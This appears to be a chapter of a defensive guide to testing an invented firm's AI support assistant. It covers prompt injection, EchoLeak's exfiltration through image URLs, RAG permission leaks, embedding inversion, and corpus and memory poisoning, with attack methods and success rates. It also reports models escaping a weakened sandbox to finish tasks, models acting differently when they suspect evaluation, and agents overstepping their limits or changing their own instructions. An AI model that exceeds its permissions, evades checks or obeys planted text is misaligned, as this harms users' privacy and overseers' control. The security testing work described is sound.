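The largest gap is in prohibited actions, where indirect attacks succeeded almost nine times as often as direct ones. A tester who only typed demands into the chat would have greatly overestimated how well these agents resist attacks. However, part of the gap may come from the tasks, because the organisers designed at least some scenarios for one kind of attack.

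The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With a single query, attackers caused violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. Within ten queries, the figure was close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on two models that hadn't been in the competition. The attackers started with a collection of proven attacks, so these results give little indication of how quickly a beginner would succeed.

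The medical clerk's system prompt contained the rule against opening other patients' records, but the model filled in the patient number for the lookup function. If the function had taken the number from the user's login, no wording could have made it open someone else's record. The competition therefore measured how well models follow a rule that no code enforces. Fernway can expect similar failures wherever the last column of its permission table says that no code stops a forbidden action.

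All the models are now old. The researchers found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and the 2026 injection results also vary widely between models. Choosing a newer model may therefore help Fernway a lot or hardly at all.

### Leaving a weakened sandbox

Those tests all had an attacker. Anthropic has also measured how often its models cross a boundary to finish a task, using a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything outside it. Help Net Security reports that the company deliberately weakened the sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. In those scenarios, as in a blocked-route test, the correct response was to leave the task unfinished.

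| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell from 39% to 3.1% within months, but 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is still about 56. The figures cover actual use of outside files and credentials, so they don't measure how often a model looked for a way out and failed.

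The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test might follow the rules more carefully than it would in real use, but the published rates don't show how much of the fall this explains.

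The scenarios were also deliberately unusual. Reyes's requests normally have a legitimate solution, so a model at Fernway would have fewer reasons to overstep than one given an impossible task. But an assistant handles far more requests than any test includes. Fernway is better off running its own blocked-route tests than using a percentage from Anthropic's.

### Evidence from commercial assessments

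ZwillGen has tested several agents for clients, including workflow tools and personal assistants. It says the agents repeatedly used methods the testers hadn't asked for or expected, some of them outside the agents' assigned limits. In some cases, an agent that was only supposed to find and organise information developed a working exploit. Some agents could also change part of their own operating instructions, so restrictions written there couldn't reliably limit them.

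These accounts are useful because they concern complete products, whereas most published tests use simulated tools. But they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. ZwillGen doesn't name the products or the models behind them, and it gives no number of tests or failures, so "repeatedly" could mean most runs or a handful. It also sells the assessments it describes. A tester at Fernway can reasonably use its list of failures to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how likely those failures are.

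### Model training or enforced permissions

Developers can try to keep an agent within its boundary by training the model to respect it, or by writing code that refuses forbidden actions. OWASP favours code, and advises developers to have the systems that receive an agent's requests check each one against policy rather than let the model decide what is allowed. Lynch and Harang tell developers to assume that prompt injection will succeed. On that assumption, a model's good behaviour can't be the only protection for anything valuable.

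The test results support this view, since even the best models in Anthropic's sandbox test sometimes went beyond their permitted actions. A correct ownership check in the refund function, like the corrected email function, doesn't depend on the model. The check is also much easier to test, because the tester can call the function directly and get the same result each time.

Code can enforce the user's rights and most of the operator's policy, because both depend on facts in Fernway's records, but it usually can't determine what the task calls for. No check in the refund function would have detected that Reyes wanted a new mug instead of her money. Fernway could ask customers to confirm every refund, but they would soon find that annoying, and the assistant would save the company less work.

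The gym case is a stronger argument for training. Andrew couldn't add an ownership check to the gym's booking system. He could have required the agent to get his approval before acting, but once it was free to use the site, only its own behaviour protected the other members. ASD therefore tells individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and review their actions, and tells companies that run online services to authenticate users properly. As more people use agents on websites they don't control, the model's own behaviour will probably matter more.

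Human approval can cover some of what code can't judge, but only if people don't have to give it too often. Lynch and Harang suggest tracking data from untrusted sources and requiring more approval once it is involved. Applied literally, this would stop Fernway's assistant from doing anything alone, because every conversation starts with an outsider's email. It would be more workable to require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as a large refund.

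Fernway should therefore handle ownership, totals and recipients in code, and rely on the model mainly to understand what the customer wants. The model will still misunderstand some requests, so those mistakes need to be easy to correct. If the assistant refunds Reyes's mug by mistake, she can tell Fernway and get the replacement she asked for. OWASP also recommends logging actions and limiting how many an agent can take in a given time. These measures won't prevent a violation, but they give people a chance to notice the first few before there are hundreds.

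## Testing for unauthorized retrieval of documents

Unauthorized retrieval occurs when a system fetches or reveals a document that the person asking has no right to read. When Ana Reyes wrote about her broken lamp, the assistant's search also fetched another customer's ticket about a vase. Reyes has no right to read that ticket, so Fernway has a fault even if the assistant never mentions the vase.

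### How the search chooses passages

Fernway's software cuts each document into passages, often a paragraph or two long. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the software finds the passages with the nearest vectors. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, state the usual rule, which in words is:

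passages fetched = the k passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector

The number k is usually small, and Zeng and colleagues mostly used two. The software then adds these passages to the context.

The retrieval rule doesn't depend on who is asking. A complaint about a broken lamp resembles one about a broken vase, so the search returns the vase ticket unless something else prevents it.

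### Where a permission check can go

One option is to check permissions before the search. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a system for a customer with highly sensitive files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The software copies each file's list of permitted users and groups into the index, and each search covers only passages that the person asking may read.

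The makers of OpenFGA, a program for managing permissions, recommend checking a user's access after the search but before the model reads anything. Microsoft's engineers warn against this because by then the forbidden text has reached the application. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also says a check after the search is not enough on its own for regulated data, since one failure passes the text to the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, cites a test in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. That figure probably counts text that reached the software, so it reflects how much depends on the filter rather than how often users saw secrets.

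The later check can consult the current permissions, while a filter before the search usually works from a copy that may be out of date. But the later check can leave Reyes with no results if the nearest passages all belong to other people. Fernway can use both, with the later check catching passages the filter wrongly lets through.

Fernway has neither. It relies on a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to keep each customer's details private. The software has already given the model the ticket, and the model may apply that instruction differently in every reply, so the sentence is not an access control. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that permission decisions must be made outside the language model and must be deterministic, meaning that the same facts always give the same answer. A second model acting as a guard has the same weakness. In *ARBITER* (2025), a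 model that enforced users' roles was right 85% of the time, and Liu and colleagues note that a simple fixed filter did better.

Even a fixed filter depends on accurate labels. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, 12.5% of documents had no permission label, and the software treated those as open to everyone. Models then copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Hiding unlabelled documents will frustrate some users, but it avoids this leak.

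### Fetched, used and quoted

The tester records separately whether the search fetches a forbidden passage, whether the passage influences the answer, and whether the assistant quotes it. A passage can influence the answer without being quoted. For example, the assistant might offer Reyes a refund more readily because it has read in the ticket that Fernway paid for the vase.

Liu and colleagues show that a test that checks only for quotation can miss a lot of leaked information. They added a guard that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document, which cut the copying of long passages to zero. An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, compared with 3.3% after one question.

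At Fernway, the fault begins when a forbidden passage reaches the model's context, because after that only the model's judgement protects it. If a check removes the passage before it reaches the context, the tester records a blocked attempt, as with a refund call that the code rejects.

### Hard cases

Suppose Reyes asks whether anyone has complained about her driver, and the assistant replies that it can't discuss the complaint from her neighbour. This is unauthorized retrieval, because the reply reveals that the complaint exists. The same can happen when an assistant asks which of two customers called Hale she means. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore recommends checking permissions before offering a user any names to choose from.

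A permission can also change after the software builds the index. Suppose two flatmates share a Fernway account and one moves out on Monday, but the index copies permissions only on Fridays. Until Friday, the former flatmate can still find the other's complaints. This access is unauthorized from Monday, because the right to read depends on Fernway's decision, not the index's copy of it. Microsoft's engineers acknowledge the same delay in their design, and their customer accepted it within limits. For stricter cases, Microsoft recommends querying SharePoint directly so that current permissions apply.

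Two documents that anyone may read can together reveal something that should stay private. For example, a help article might name the driver for Mill Lane, and a service notice might say that the Mill Lane driver is off sick, which together disclose a named employee's health. This isn't unauthorized retrieval, because no search filter has failed. The tester should still report it, and Fernway can fix it by removing the name from the article.

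The last case is a file that someone has shared too widely by mistake. If an employee marks a list of customers' addresses as public and the assistant shows it to Reyes, the filter has correctly applied a wrong setting. Fernway never meant to give her access to the list, so the retrieval is unauthorized, but the fix is to correct the file's setting. A tester can look for such files by asking the assistant about addresses, salaries and passwords from an ordinary account.

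### A test with two accounts

The basic test needs two invented customers, each with a ticket that the other is not allowed to read. As in the system prompt test, each ticket contains a canary and an odd but harmless fact that would still be recognizable if paraphrased.

1. Ask about each ticket from its owner's account. If the search can't find a ticket for its owner, its failure to find it for anyone else proves nothing.
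2. From each account, ask about the other customer's ticket in several ways. Some questions should name the customer, and others should only describe a similar problem.
3. Record what the search returned, what reached the context and what the assistant replied.
4. Remove the other customer's ticket, ask again and compare the replies.
5. Withdraw one customer's right to a ticket and repeat the question until the search stops returning it, to measure the delay.
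6. Send a search request that doesn't identify any customer.

Repeating a query normally retrieves the same passages, so the tester needs to try many wordings to test the search and repeat queries many times to test the model. If a canary appears in the context but not in the search results, the cause may be a cross-session leak.

Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* describes how two 2025 preview versions of the search service returned every document when an application had valid credentials but didn't identify the user making the request. Microsoft changed this in November 2025. The service also has a setting that lets an authorised administrator search the whole index regardless of permissions, which a tester can use to see which documents should be missing from each account's results.

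### Two customers' tickets

At Fernway, the tester invents two customers, Lind and Okoro. Lind's ticket is about a cracked teapot that arrived wrapped in sheet music, and Okoro's is about a clock that the driver left with a florist. The tester sends each question 20 times. In these invented results, "used" means that the reply quotes or otherwise reflects something from the ticket.

| Account | Ticket | Question | Fetched | Used | Canary quoted |
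|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind | Own | Asks for news of his claim | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Lind | Okoro's | Asks about Okoro's clock by name | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Lind | Okoro's | Says his own clock hasn't arrived | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Okoro | Own | Asks for news of her claim | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Okoro | Lind's | Asks about Lind's teapot by name | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Okoro | Lind's | Says her own teapot arrived cracked | 20 | 5 | 1 |

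A tester who checked only the replies for canaries would find three leaks in 80 attempts to reach the other customer's ticket, but according to the log, the search retrieved that forbidden ticket all 80 times. Openly suspicious questions leaked the least, and questions about ordinary problems leaked more, probably because the model recognised the suspicious ones as requests for someone else's details.

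Fernway adds a filter that limits the ticket search to the customer's own account. The software supplies the account number, so the model can't change it. Examples of how staff handled earlier complaints still help the assistant, so Fernway also builds a separate collection of past cases without names, addresses or other identifying details. On the rerun, the search fetches the other customer's ticket in none of the 80 attempts and the customer's own ticket every time.

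### How much attackers can extract

Some attackers try to extract as much of a document collection as they can. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues attacked retrieval systems using prompts with one part to steer the search and another to make the model repeat what it had retrieved. They tried 250 prompts on a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. In response to 116 of the prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo copied at least 20 tokens from the emails word for word.

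Newer models can still leak heavily. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks with 200 queries each. On the Enron emails, Zeng and colleagues' method extracted 69.5% of the possible maximum from GPT-5.1. That maximum is the number of passages an attacker would get if every query returned only new ones, not the size of the whole collection.

Zhang and colleagues found that they could estimate leakage by multiplying the share of the maximum that the search fetched by the share of queries in which the model repeated fetched text. In one attack on GPT-5.1, these shares were 47.3% and 77.5%. Their product is 36.7%, and the measured leakage was 36.8%.

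The model's share varied widely. The attack that extracted 88.3% from Gemini 3 Flash got only 6.8% from DeepSeek-V3, but a different attack on DeepSeek-V3 got 64.4%. Models that followed instructions better also tended to leak more, so Fernway can't count on a model upgrade to solve the problem. A permission filter works on retrieval instead, and the model can't repeat other people's tickets if the search never fetches them.

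### Finding out whether a document exists

Membership inference means working out whether a particular document is in the collection, without necessarily reading it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a system tends to answer more accurately and consistently when its collection contains the text in question, and that an attacker can measure the difference. At Fernway, a landlord might use this to learn whether a tenant has complained about stolen parcels.

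*DCMI* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that was 94.35% accurate at detecting whether a document was in a system built on Flan-T5, an old model. The attack is less useful when most of the documents an attacker guesses are absent. If only one in 100 is present, and the attack errs equally often in both directions, it will produce about six false alarms for each document it finds.

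Limiting the number of questions offers little protection, since *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes an attack that needs only five queries. Some services instead add random noise to the search scores to limit what any one account can learn. Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, shows that the leakage grows with the square root of the number of cooperating accounts. Twenty-five accounts would therefore leak about five times the limit for one.

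Fernway's tester can check whether Lind could learn that Okoro's ticket exists by comparing the assistant's replies to Lind with and without the ticket in the collection. If the replies differ consistently, even if only in how the assistant refuses, Lind can tell that the ticket exists.

### Turning vectors back into text

An index of vectors looks like meaningless numbers, so a company may guard it less carefully than the documents. But Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 how to recover text from its vector, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026). One model guesses the text from a stolen vector. The attacker turns the guess into a vector with the same embedding model, and a second model uses the difference between the two vectors to improve the guess. After repeated corrections, the best version of the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

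Elaasar and Lopes tried the method on newer commercial embedding models, with texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five corrections. They recovered 47.4% of health-related requests and 24.5% of general ones from the vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring differences in capitalization. Many of the health requests may have been easy to guess because they used stock phrases. Fernway's tickets are longer, which probably makes exact recovery harder, but a thief might need only a name and a street.

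Adding noise to the vectors doesn't reliably prevent someone from recovering the text. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes a program that first removes much of the noise and scored about 154% higher than the 2023 method on a standard measure of word overlap. This relative gain doesn't show how readable the recovered text was.

Deleted documents are also at risk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a popular vector database. They could still read all 500 vectors from its index file because the database had only hidden them from searches. In a test on 98 deleted biographies, they recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, perhaps because their program had not been trained on similar text.

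This attack requires the raw files, which a thief could get from a backup but a customer can't reach. Fernway's tester can delete a canary ticket and ask an administrator to check whether its vector is still in the index file. Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend encrypting the vectors and destroying the key on deletion. When they did this, they recovered no personal details.

### EchoLeak

Even a filter that enforces every permission correctly can fail to protect a document from an attacker who uses someone else's access. Aim Labs, the research department of the security firm Aim Security, found such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

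An outside attacker sent an employee an email that covered many everyday office topics, so that Copilot's search was likely to fetch it later. The email's instructions were worded as if for the human reader, which got it past Microsoft's injection detector. When the employee asked Copilot about one of those topics, the model's context held both the email and private material. The model followed the email's instructions and put the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

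Microsoft had safeguards against outside links and images, but Aim Labs found ways around them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the fix in May. INCIBE's public entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), is dated 11 June and gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks.

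EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection that made Copilot a confused deputy. It doesn't fit the definition of unauthorized retrieval, and a test with two accounts would not have found it, because the employee had a right to read everything the search fetched.

Fernway could have the same weakness, because its repaired email function checks the recipient but not the text. A lamp seller's hidden instruction could therefore make the assistant add an image to its reply and put the customer's home address in the image's URL. If the customer's mail program loads images automatically, the seller gets the home address as soon as the customer opens the reply.

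To test this, the tester plants such an instruction in an order confirmation and puts a canary in the customer's own ticket, then searches the outgoing reply for web addresses that contain the canary. Sending replies as plain text would stop images from loading, but a customer could still click a link, so the function should also remove links to sites that Fernway hasn't approved.

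## Testing for poisoning of the document collection

A permission filter controls who can read a document, but it doesn't check whether the document is true. If someone changes the deadline for damage claims in Fernway's help library, the search will fetch the altered article for any customer who asks about damage. Altering or planting documents like this is called corpus poisoning, and it can change the assistant's actions as well as its answers.

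Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set two conditions for a successful attack. The search has to fetch the planted text when someone asks the question the attacker cares about, and the text then has to make the model give the answer the attacker wants. The overall chance is the product of the two:

chance of success = chance that the search fetches the text × chance that the text changes the answer once fetched

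Suppose the search fetches one planted article for 90% of questions, and the article changes the answer in 10% of those cases. The search fetches another for 10% of questions, and that one changes the answer in 90% of those cases. Both attacks succeed for 9% of questions, so a tester who measured only the final answers couldn't tell them apart. But Fernway would need to improve the model's handling of conflicting articles in the first case and watch for better-targeted articles in the second.

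Zou and colleagues found that an attack rarely works unless the search fetches the planted text and the text leads the model to give the false answer. When they planted copies of the question alone, the search fetched them every time, but only 3% of the answers were the false ones they wanted. Texts optimised only to produce the false answer did no better, because the search never fetched them.

The formula assumes that the model never gives the false answer without the planted text, which a run with nothing planted can check.

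### What counts as poisoning

Training-data poisoning changes the model itself. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that 250 malicious documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters about equally, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Deleting such documents after training doesn't undo their effect, whereas a poisoned help article stops working once Fernway has removed every copy. The figure of 250 doesn't apply to help libraries, where one article may be enough.

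Published accounts sometimes mix up the terms. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) classifies a poisoned support page as "data and model poisoning", although the page contains hidden instructions and no model trains on it. That attack is both corpus poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A planted article that only gives the wrong deadline is poisoning without injection, so a filter that looks for instructions will probably miss it.

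Honest errors, such as leaving last year's refund rules in the library, can do the same damage as poisoning. An employee who knowingly republishes the outdated page to help an accomplice is poisoning the collection. The tester can measure the effect the same way in both cases, but in the second, Fernway would investigate the employee as well as correct the page.

A biased but true review is harder to classify. Suppose Fernway lets suppliers add reviews of packing materials, and a box maker writes one that mentions only the tests its boxes won. If the company posts the review once under its own name, readers can judge the source, and Fernway's assistant should say whose opinion it is repeating. If the company posts it under ten customers' names to crowd out other reviews, it has poisoned the corpus even though every sentence is true. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant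 Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a planted document can displace legitimate evidence before the model follows any instruction.

A competitor's search-optimised article matters only if the assistant can search the web. Marketers already write pages for AI systems to cite, and an accurate comparison of courier prices is advertising, even if Fernway would rather not show it to customers. It is poisoning to publish a false claim, such as that Fernway has stopped paying for broken lamps, so that assistants will repeat it.

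### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues attacked a collection of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers, picked a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. Each text began with the question itself, so that the search would retrieve it, followed by a short invented passage supporting the wrong answer. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the planted answer to 97% of the questions, as did GPT-4. With PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 99% and 91% of questions in two larger collections.

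The search passed only five texts to the model for each question, and about 96% of those were planted, even though the poison was only five texts among 2.7 million. The experiment therefore shows how these models, which are now old, behaved when nearly all their evidence was false.

The attacker in this experiment couldn't read the collection or send questions to the system, but could add texts and knew the exact wording of each question. *The RAG Paradox* (2025) objects that outsiders don't have users' questions. This is a smaller obstacle at Fernway, where anyone can guess roughly how a customer would ask about a broken parcel. Write access is harder to get, because an attacker would need an editor's account to add five help articles. Another editor might also notice that all five open with the same question.

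### Attacks with one document

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that PoisonedRAG works only when the system retrieves more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, needs one planted text per question and presents the false answer as the latest information. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes a single document that combines a chain of supporting evidence with signs of authority. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also disguises its document as an update, and its attacker doesn't need to query the target system.

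One document is a much more realistic requirement for an attacker with a stolen password. The disguise also suits a company like Fernway, whose policies do change, so a model that ignored every notice of a new deadline would give customers outdated answers.

These attacks still work on newer models. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested CorruptRAG against systems with a reranker, a second model that rescores the search results and keeps the most relevant. The attack succeeded on 82.4% of questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 48.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

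### Attacks that block answers

An attacker may want to stop the assistant from answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single "blocker" document could make a system refuse to answer a particular question. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes three ways to write a blocker document. The attacker can include an instruction to refuse, have another model write text that leads to a refusal, or keep revising the text until the target's reply resembles a refusal.

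To revise the text, an attacker must question the target repeatedly, and *Machine Against the RAG* acknowledges that many real attackers could ask only a few questions. It also found that documents written this way were easy to detect. At Fernway, an attacker could ask questions by email but would still need access to the library, which an employee with a grudge has. A blocker about damage claims could send every claimant to the human staff, so the tester should count refusals as well as false answers.

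### Retests on more realistic systems

Commercial systems usually cut documents into passages and often rerank them, steps that many early experiments left out. When Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added both steps in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, PoisonedRAG's success rate on the Wikipedia questions fell from 88.2% to 13.3% with GPT-4o, and from 85.7% to 12.3% with the newer Qwen3-Max. They then wrote poison in which each passage made sense on its own and answered the question directly. It succeeded on 92.2% of questions with GPT-4o and 94.1% with Qwen3-Max. Their main tests assume that the attacker can practise on search and reranking models similar to the target's, which is plausible when a company uses open models.

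Jung and colleagues measured a much higher success rate for the original attack. With a reranker, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 61.3% of questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 62.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. They used a different set of questions and planted ten texts for each. Passage length may also explain part of the gap, since Nie and colleagues split documents into passages of 128 to 512 characters, and the shortest setting would split even PoisonedRAG's brief texts. Fernway's passages are a paragraph or two long, so it shouldn't count on the lower figure.

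The most realistic assumption is that an attacker can write to a page that anyone can edit. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested programs that search the web many times and write a report. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics and found that the programs repeatedly retrieved the same forum threads and videos. For each topic, they chose the user-written page that a program fetched most often and added about 13 words recommending an invented business or product.

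One of the programs, Co-STORM, received the altered text in 60.6% of runs and named the invented entity in 50.6% of the reports from those runs, so the attack succeeded 30.7% of the time. Targeting more pages raised the 60.6% figure to about 66%. The researchers' software added the words to the search results before they reached the program, without editing any real pages. Any red teamer can safely copy this method.

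The programs used GPT-4o-mini, an old model. The researchers also chose their target pages by watching the programs' searches, which a real attacker would have to guess. But the attack requires only a forum account. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a forum on medical supplements recognised that spammers were targeting the forum in this way and changed its rules.

### Poisoned agent memory

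Some agents keep notes from one conversation to the next, and an attacker can poison these notes too. The agent must store the attacker's text before a later search can fetch it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring storage, retrieval and use separately, since the agent may summarise the text when storing it, or discard it.

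In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) did this for five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna. They added an instruction to something the agent read during its first task, such as an email, and then gave the agent ordinary tasks. The table shows results for 93 sequences of tasks.

| Memory system | Sequences in which it stored the text | Later tasks in which it fetched the text | Later tasks in which the attack worked | Sequences with at least one success |
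|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Graphiti stored the text almost every time but fetched it in only a third of later tasks. Once the text was back in the context, it changed the agent's behaviour in 23% of tasks, about as often as with A-MEM. Rewriting the text to suit each memory system raised the share of A-MEM sequences with at least one success to 71.0%.

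These agents began with empty memories, which helped the attacker. Yang and colleagues also tested mixed tasks with about 50 ordinary conversations already in each memory. In that test, the attack never worked in later tasks with Letta, but it worked at least once in 45.2% of sequences with Memora. A tester should therefore fill the memory with realistic notes before planting anything.

How realistic these attacks are depends on how the attacker inserts the text. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises two earlier attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA, for requiring direct access to the memory or to the victim's agent. Sending an email that the agent will read is much easier. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that earlier attacks also fail against agents that select what to remember. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) nevertheless reports an average success rate of 50.46% across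 six classes of attack, and finds that existing defences against prompt injection protect only partially.

If Fernway lets its assistant keep notes on returning customers, the tester can start with Promptfoo's memory test. The tool gives the agent a fact to remember, sends a message meant to corrupt that memory, and then asks a question that depends on the original fact. The tester should also put the corrupting text in an order confirmation, because a lamp seller can't write in the customer's chat.

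### A test of the help library

Fernway's threat model already covers employees who edit the library and criminals who steal their passwords. The tester also checks for less obvious sources of text, such as a program that imports articles from a supplier. The new permission filter stops text in one customer's old tickets from reaching another customer, but a customer's false claim about Fernway's policy could still reach others if staff copy it into the collection of anonymous past cases.

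The test at Fernway could then go like this:

1. Copy the library to a separate test index with the same passage length, search settings and model as the live one.
2. Write 100 differently worded questions about the deadline for damage claims, and record the answers before planting anything.
3. Plant a harmless false fact. The real deadline is 30 days, so the tester writes 41 and adds the canary HERON-52.
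4. Ask all the questions again, varying the number of planted texts and where they appear.
5. Record whether the search fetched a planted passage, and whether the answer gave 41 days as the deadline.
6. For each false answer, remove the planted passage from the context, leave the other passages in the same order, and run the model again. If the false deadline disappears, the planted passage caused it.
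7. Delete everything planted, rebuild the index and repeat the questions.

The questions should differ from any wording in the planted text, or the test will make the search look easier to fool than it is. These are invented results for the 100 questions:

| What the tester planted | Fetched | Answers with the false deadline | Share of fetched cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | None |
| A sentence at the end of an article on parcel sizes | 12 | 3 | 25% |
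| One new article on claims | 64 | 16 | 25% |
| Three new articles on claims | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| A changed number in the existing claims article | 95 | 93 | 98% |

The most effective attack is to change a number in the genuine article, which takes no technical skill. A new article has to compete with the genuine one, but an edit removes the correct number that would contradict the false one. Research on planted texts is therefore of little help in assessing Fernway's worst case, an editor who can change the official policy on their own.

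The tester also checks whether the false deadline changes what the assistant does. A test customer claims $38 for a lamp that arrived broken 35 days ago. The assistant pays, because the refund function checks for damage but doesn't check the date. Fernway can protect its money by adding a date check in code, but the assistant will still tell customers they have 41 days, and some will wait too long to claim.

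To verify the removal, the tester searches the index, saved answers and any stored notes for both HERON-52 and the number 41, since a summary could keep the false deadline and drop the canary. Clean answers do not prove that the planted text is gone, because hiding a document from the search may leave its vector in the index file, as the tests on deleted records showed.

### Whether defences work, and what they cost

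A defence can stop some false answers and cause others. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) therefore ran each question four times: with clean and with poisoned documents, each with the defence on and off. They tested TrustRAG, a defence that discards suspiciously similar passages and tries to resolve conflicts between documents and the model's own knowledge. With one planted text per question, TrustRAG appeared to prevent 20 false answers out of 100 and introduce 20 new ones.

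That count came from a program that looked for the false answer anywhere in the reply. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 replies that had changed, they confirmed 16 of the prevented failures but only six of the new ones. In the other 14 supposed new failures, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

Their simplest defence, an instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, raised the share of replies that endorsed the false answer from 35% to 61%. The model was Llama 3 8B, which is small and old, so newer models may respond better. Fernway would still need to test such a warning before relying on it.

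Filters can also score well in a test by detecting a quirk of its poisoned texts. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences and found that at least eight used poison containing the exact question. When they deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's texts, the search still fetched 93% of them, but the share missed by the RAGuard filter rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Jung and colleagues exploited this weakness with an attack that mixes false claims with ordinary text and leaves out the question. A filter that looked for the question cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 9.2% with GPT-5.4-mini, but the new attack succeeded 75.5% of the time.

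Detection also depends on how many texts the attacker plants. One detector that Dahal and Xiong tested caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used a single text but none that used five, probably because the planted texts no longer stood out once they filled the results.

Checking whether documents agree has a similar limit, since planted texts can outnumber genuine ones. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a filter that looked for contradictions also discarded 42% of clean documents. They found that 12 of the 21 evaluations didn't report the share of clean documents discarded at the settings in use. If Fernway's claim deadline appears in only one article, there is nothing to compare it with.

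A defence can sharply reduce the share of correct answers when the model depends on the documents. Jung and colleagues tested the TrustRAG defence on questions about fictional news, which couldn't have been in the model's training data. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the fetched documents, and the share of correct answers fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. On older questions about real facts, it fell only from 49.1% to 43.7%, because the model could answer many of them without the documents. Fernway's policies are more like the fictional news, so a defence that does little harm on a public benchmark could make Fernway's assistant nearly useless.

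*Cordon-MAS* (2026) measures this effect as the share of clean questions the system still answers. Fernway should count only correct answers, because that measure would also include confident wrong answers, such as an incorrect deadline.

Controls on sources avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on recognising false text. Zhang and colleagues found that excluding user-written pages blocked their attack but made the reports worse. Fernway has an easier choice, since it writes its own policies. It can require a second employee to approve any change to a policy article, and let the assistant answer policy questions only from approved versions. The software should also record who wrote and approved each passage, so that Fernway can find every passage written or approved through a stolen account.

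The tester can repeat the 100 questions with these controls on, trying to make the change from one editor account. If the altered article never reaches the index, the attack fails whatever the wording. The tester should then submit a genuine policy change and measure how long it takes to appear in the assistant's answers, because customers will get the old deadline until someone approves the new one.

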